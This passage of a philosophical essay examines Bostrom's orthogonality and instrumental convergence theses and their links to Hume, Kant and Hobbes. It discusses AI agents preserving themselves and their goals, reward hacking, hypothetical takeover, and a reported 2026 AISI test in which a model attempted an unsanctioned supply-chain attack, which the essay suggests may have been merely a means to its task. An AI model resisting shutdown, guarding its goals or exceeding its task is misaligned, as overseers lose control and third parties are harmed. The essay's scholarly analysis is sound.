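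Kong objects mainly to Korsgaard's use of Kant. Kant derived the means from the idea of willing a particular end, whereas Korsgaard derives them from the idea of being a rational agent, which lets her trace instrumental and moral reason to the same source. Kong thinks this weakens morality. She uses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has resolved to kill someone and is in some way committed to doing it. On Korsgaard's view, as Kong describes it, he would already be willing his plan as a universal law and would have to give it up. Kong says instead that he reasons perfectly well by the standards of instrumental reason, and that his plan is wrong by a separate, moral standard. She argues that the standards of instrumental reason come from sound knowledge of the world and from what works in practice.

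This preserves the common-sense description of the Mafioso. It helps less with the man on the sofa, who already knows what he needs to know about dentists. As an objection about Kant, it no longer has much force against Korsgaard, because Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, now argues that Kant misunderstood his own hypothetical imperatives. "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who will to be healthy. But the general principle that we must take the means to the ends we will applies to every rational being, whatever they want, so it isn't hypothetical. She argues that if Kant saw no difficulty in how that principle binds us, he had no special reason to worry about how morality does.

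In the same paper, Korsgaard says that a hypothetical imperative gives someone a reason only if both the end and the means are morally permissible. On this view, the poisoner has no reason to choose the large dose. That may be right about reasons, but he has still worked out the dose correctly, and we need a way to say so. Wallace's account provides one, since it requires a person's attitudes to cohere without treating every end as a source of reasons.

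Wallace's rule covers only *necessary* means, but most practical thinking is about means that merely help, such as starting a conference paper tomorrow when next week might do. He concedes that the requirement to take helpful means probably applies only to ends that the person endorses as good or worth pursuing. The choice in the foxglove table is about means that merely help, because the patient might recover even on the large dose and might die with no dose at all. But endorsing an end doesn't make it good, and a poisoner who sincerely thinks his victim's death worth bringing about meets Wallace's condition as fully as the physician does.

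## The orthogonality thesis and its debt to Hobbes, Hume and Kant

Hume would have expected to find some trace of kindness even in the poisoner who works out the right dose, because the poisoner is still a human being. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considered agents in which nobody could expect to find any. One example is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. It would count the sand for the sake of counting it, not for money or out of curiosity, and it would do everything else only to help it count.

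### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. Nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent, including a supremely intelligent one whose final goal is to count grains of sand.

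Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He chose this sense because he wanted to work out what powerful machines would do, and a machine can have enormous effects whether or not anyone would call its behaviour prudent or moral.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but says it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what it was aiming at. He then restates the thesis as the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any remaining goal, which would include a goal as simple as counting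 sand.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that bad goals are likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it also does not imply that anyone could easily give a machine a particular goal. Armstrong thinks it is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence will not supply good goals by itself.

The simplest argument for the thesis comes from decision theory. The physician and the poisoner used the same table of chances and the same procedure, and only their utilities differed. Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true of a machine built this way, with a separate utility function, because its designers can replace the function and leave everything else alone. But neural networks and human beings have no separate utility function, so he needs another argument for them.

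Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine giving such an agent the goal of counting sand and asking it to design a machine with the same goal that could exist in our world. If the design would work, the machine is possible, even though its designer is not. Armstrong also imagines a human society that has a million years to design such a machine, perhaps because some powerful being will destroy everyone if they fail. Anyone who rejects the thesis for this goal has to say that all these attempts would fail.

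This makes the thesis look hard to deny, but it does not prove it. Someone who thinks that reason can assess final ends could say that the designers would fail because a clever enough machine would see that counting sand was not worth doing.

### Which of the older claims the thesis needs

The thesis is a much stronger version of the possibility claim. Aristotle, Machiavelli and Kant allowed that great skill could serve bad ends, but they were thinking of human ends such as wealth, power and revenge. Bostrom extends the claim to almost any end and to levels of skill far above our own. Hobbes would probably have resisted this, because he thought people become clever through strong desires for things that take planning to get. Bostrom could answer that a machine may get its skill from its designers.

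The thesis does not need the scope claim. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would book an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday came, he would suffer and mind it as much as anyone. Parfit thought this pattern of concern irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man might still plan his journey to the clinic perfectly. His ends could be irrational in some fuller sense without making him any less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

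Nor does it need the motivation claim, although that claim would help. One might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe that it ought not to hurt people, and that this belief would change what it did. If beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, the objection fails. Bostrom then describes three ways in which the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong about this:

- The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do.
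- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- It might work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire, and still steer events towards a goal.

Most of Hume's opponents should accept that a desire can override moral knowledge. Kant thought that a thief knows the moral law but puts self-love first, and even Clarke allowed that passion can interfere with our perception of what is fitting. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge always overrides desire in a sufficiently intelligent mind would disagree.

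The second possibility is more doubtful for a machine that has to deal with people, since it could hardly predict them without learning a lot about their morals. But it could learn about those morals without accepting them, just as a spy can learn the rules of a religion and predict what its followers will do on a feast day without believing any of it.

The thesis requires only a weak form of the naming claim. Bostrom needs a word that refers to skill in choosing means without implying approval of the end, but he does not need to show that ordinary speakers use "intelligence" this way. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers take it to mean more than this skill. Armstrong would have preferred "efficiency" to "intelligence". If they had used "practical wisdom" in Aristotle's sense, the thesis would have been false by definition.

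### What its authors took from Hume and Kant

The link with Hume is explicit but fairly loose. Bostrom compares the thesis to Hume's theory of motivation, and says that the theory can support the thesis but that the thesis does not presuppose it. Armstrong calls the thesis analogous to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but narrower, because "intelligence" and "final goals" carry less moral meaning than "reason" and "morality".

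Bostrom's summary, which treats belief and motive as separate, is also simpler than Hume's own view. Hume allowed that some beliefs produce new desires, so his theory doesn't guarantee that moral beliefs would fail to motivate a machine. Whether they would motivate it depends on how the machine is engineered.

Hume could also rely on human hearts being very much alike, but Bostrom begins by arguing that we can't assume artificial minds will be like ours. He says that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably have evolved to care about food, injury or offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake.

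Two years before Bostrom's paper, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that the dispute between Hume and Kant might have "enormous practical consequences". He was considering what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. If Hume is right, a system could have any degree of intelligence and rationality and still value anything, so its designers would have to get its values right. If Kant is right that a fully rational being is fully moral, and if intelligence goes with rationality, then the intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". The later machines might replace values their designers had given them with better ones.

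Chalmers sees several ways this hopeful argument could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain. He also points out that nobody has shown that every artificial intelligence must keep its goals separate from its reasoning, or that human beings do.

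Kant's writings support the hopeful argument less than readers might expect. The clever being in his footnote in the *Religion*, which never suspects that there is a moral law, closely resembles Bostrom's second possibility, though the resemblance is no evidence that Bostrom took the idea from Kant. Kant's nation of devils also combines intelligence with bad ends. It suggests that a good constitution might control such agents, but only if they have something to lose and cannot overpower the police.

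### Instrumental convergence and Hobbes

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. He argues that we can therefore predict some of what a machine would do, even if it could have almost any goal.

The sand counter cannot count if somebody dismantles it, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a future version that preferred poetry would not finish the count, and a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it count faster. Bostrom stresses that it need not have a drive or urge to do any of these things. Most people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

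Hobbes had similarly argued that people with different desires all seek power. But when Bostrom introduces the idea, he credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who published two papers on it in 2008. Armstrong compares it to John Rawls's "primary goods", the things people have reason to want whatever else they want. Hobbes anticipated the idea, but nothing in these passages suggests that he was a source for it.

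Hobbes's people want power partly because their desires keep changing, whereas Bostrom's agent tries to keep its final goal fixed. Hobbes also thought that many people would rather obey a common power than keep competing. This solution is harder to apply to a machine much stronger than any government. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that it matters more for such machines to obey the law than to share our values, and Chalmers replied that a far more powerful system with different values would have little reason to obey it.

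Bostrom comes close on one point to a reading of Hobbes discussed earlier, on which a prisoner has a selfish reason to become a man of his word. Bostrom says that an agent might miss good bargains if nobody trusts it, so it could have a reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal and to let others inspect it to confirm the change.

### Whether one sense of intelligence is enough

People often use the orthogonality thesis to argue that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument as combining this thesis with a second premise, that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises but say that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between them.

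According to Müller and Cannon, when people predict superintelligence they mean general intelligence, like that of humans but much greater, whereas the intelligence they assume in defending orthogonality is instrumental and serves whatever goal it has. Humans can also reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so a machine that surpassed us at almost everything should be able to do this too.

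They then ask whether a purely instrumental machine would be dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, so it cannot plan to steal electricity. To become a threat, it would have to consider what outside the game affects its chances of winning. They see no reason why a machine that could do this couldn't also consider whether winning is worthwhile. They imagine an improved Go program that is supposed to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than Go. They call this distinction arbitrary.

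The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the Go program could *consider* whether some things matter more than Go, but says it does not follow that the program would accept that they do. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program's only standard of value is the number of games it wins, the claim that something else matters more is false by that standard, and a very intelligent program would recognize this.

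The same reasoning explains why the program would seldom change its goal. Suppose the sand counter considers whether to protect the island's wildlife instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many grains it would count under each, and changing goals would nearly always mean counting fewer. Häggström imagines one exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to smash a paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. By its own standard, the paperclip maker should accept.

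The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine could not rise above its narrow goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never really been to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. This is a serious problem, since a woman who gives up collecting stamps to become a nurse may still have once wanted the stamps for their own sake.

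Häggström still has the better answer to the charge of ambiguity, because looking more widely for means is different from questioning the end. Machiavelli's prince considers treaties, marriages and murder without asking whether he should want to rule. Müller and Cannon are right that human beings do both, and that a machine which thinks as we do might do both too. Häggström mentions a suggestion of Armstrong's that could accommodate this, namely that reflection might lead machines towards one of several stable goals. There would be fewer of these goals than the thesis allows, but more than the single correct one that some moralists hope for.

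### Whether moral knowledge would change a machine's goals

Häggström thinks the best hope of escaping his conclusion is that three disputed views are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that even similar assumptions would not rule out a superintelligence with bad goals. He first distinguishes skill in moral reasoning from final goals. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone and have no interest in acting on their conclusions. It could reconsider its goal, but it would usually have no motive to change it. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares such a superintelligence to a footballer who wants his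 team to win. Losing that desire would make his team less likely to win, because he might then join the other side.

Dung then considers moral internalism, the view that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something are necessarily motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey he cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 per cent towards the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are correct, it might seem that a machine that knew those truths would obey them.

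Dung replies with the example of a professor of ethics who can explain why theft is wrong and steals without a qualm. A strong internalist can accept that she could exist, but would say that she isn't really making a moral judgement when she says "theft is wrong", because she lacks the motive that such a judgement requires. Similarly, even if internalism is true, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

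This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the definition of a moral judgement. It works less well against Clarke, who thought that perceiving what is fitting influences a mind unless something interferes. He could say that a machine without genuine moral judgement has missed something, and so is less intelligent than it seems. Under his own definition of intelligence, Bostrom can accept that the machine may have missed something but deny that this makes it less intelligent, because it has lost none of its skill at prediction and planning.

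Human examples don't settle the matter. Armstrong lists scientists of very different character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and several who did or supported terrible things. Dung mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that few of the greatest scientists supported the Nazis. But the Nazis persecuted many of those scientists, who therefore had other reasons to oppose them.

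Dung finds better evidence in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Researchers can train programs to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks from equally arbitrary rewards. If it could not, great ability would place some limits on goals.

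In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to test whether ordinary people expect intelligence to come with morality. They call this expectation an apparent misconception about machines. According to the data record, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, they varied how intelligent a machine or a person seemed and measured whether participants inferred moral competence and moral motivation, as well as trustworthiness and danger. The participants lived in the UK and answered online in 2023.

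Treating competence and motivation separately was sensible, because inferring motivation from intelligence is riskier than inferring competence. A very intelligent machine may answer ethical questions well, but if Dung is right, we have no good reason to expect it to care about the answers. Surveys of this kind measure only what people believe about machines, not whether the thesis is true.

### Convergence on values that do not favour humans

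Even if Kant was right that reason sets ends, the result might not be good for us. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, develops this worry. It concedes that a machine could be extremely efficient without being rational in Kant's sense, but argues that a machine that reliably looked after us would have to be a rational agent, because it would have to understand from the inside what it is to have goals, pleasures and relationships. If Kant is right, the values of such agents will converge.

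The essay suggests that they might converge through knowledge, which every rational agent wants. While trying to understand the universe, machines might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this might change what they want. The purpose might not include us, though we tend to assume it would. Machines designed to be friendly might conclude that human beings do not matter, and set us aside for something higher. Trying to build friendly machines could then leave us worse off than not trying.

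Häggström takes a more definite example from Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014). If the correct morality required producing as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Because human brains would not be the best material for this, the machine might convert them too.

The essay's convergence has little to do with Kant's own moral principle, which requires maxims that could be laws for everyone and would presumably give people some protection. It fits better with the idea, shared by Aristotle and Clarke, that reason can discover which ends are worth having. Knowledge of a cosmic purpose also wouldn't automatically change a machine's desires. If the sand counter found out why the universe exists, it might keep counting sand. Still, the essay is right to separate the claim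 that reason can correct our ends from the claim that reason will protect human beings.

### Whether intelligence can be separated from values

Most of these writers assume that agents have final goals and look for means to achieve them. Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) argues that rational people do not have such goals, and that their actions belong to practices, such as mathematics, art and friendship, in which means and ends are hard to tell apart. Grietzer says that people promote something in its own manner. For example, a mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person makes the world kinder by being kind.

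Grietzer relies on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that one kind of good mathematics tends to lead to others. An elegant proof may suggest a stronger theorem, which may open up a new field. The proof was worth having and also led to more, so it would be artificial to ask whether it was a means or an end. Grietzer also argues that a scientist who cared only about spreading the truth would have reason to use bribery and slander against colleagues she believed to be mistaken. Scientists can work together because they mostly use scientific methods to promote science.

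This is an attractive description of much of human life, and it resembles the reading of Aristotle on which generous action is itself an exercise of reason. But Grietzer concedes that agents that maximise a single goal may also be a natural kind of agent. The objection therefore applies to the thesis as an account of human reason and as a plan for building machines, but it does not rule out a sand counter.

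Grietzer also admits that the limits of a practice are hard to define. A mathematician might buy amphetamines to help her work. An artificial mathematician might take over the Earth's resources to get more computing power, and it isn't obvious why that wouldn't count as doing mathematics. Grietzer's answer is that agents should approach every practice with virtues such as kindness and honesty. This answer depends mostly on the virtues, because bad practices such as pickpocketing also have standards of excellence, and pickpockets can advance their craft by picking pockets skillfully.

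Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence contains values from the start. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped the organism survive. An animal's eyes pick out food and danger rather than giving it a neutral picture of its surroundings. Any intelligence needs some such filter, because it cannot examine every possibility. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences of moves, and the possibilities in the real world are unlimited.

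Heylighen thinks language models acquire both their filter and human values from the human writing they are trained on. In his view, a model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would never propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He adds that a machine that did judge everything by one quantity would be overwhelmed by the number of things it had to consider.

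Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what is relevant, but his own example suggests that this sense can be very narrow. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible sequence of moves, and they learn which positions look promising from the single aim of winning. A poisoner can notice an unlocked cabinet, as a physician notices a rash, without considering everything in the room. So the need for a sense of relevance does not show that it must include concern for other people. Heylighen had earlier suggested that a lack of values would slow the growth of machine intelligence, and Chalmers replied that if values come from a rich environment, a machine in such an environment could acquire them.

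A recent case is also awkward for Heylighen's claim about language models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can hack. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives the models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters. On 28 July 2026, staff noticed unusual data transfers during one of these tests. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and flagged 19. In the most serious incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

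In October AISI published a further investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued what the institute calls an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on.

The incident is evidence against the idea that a model that has absorbed human values from text will reliably act on them. Heylighen acknowledges that models may act unethically while trying to help a user and need safeguards against this, and the institute had switched some safeguards off.

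But the case does not show that the model had a bad final goal. The institute had given it a hacking task, so the attack may have been only a means of completing that task. Similarly, a locksmith hired to test a bank's vault who breaks into the shop next door to reach it may only want to finish the job.
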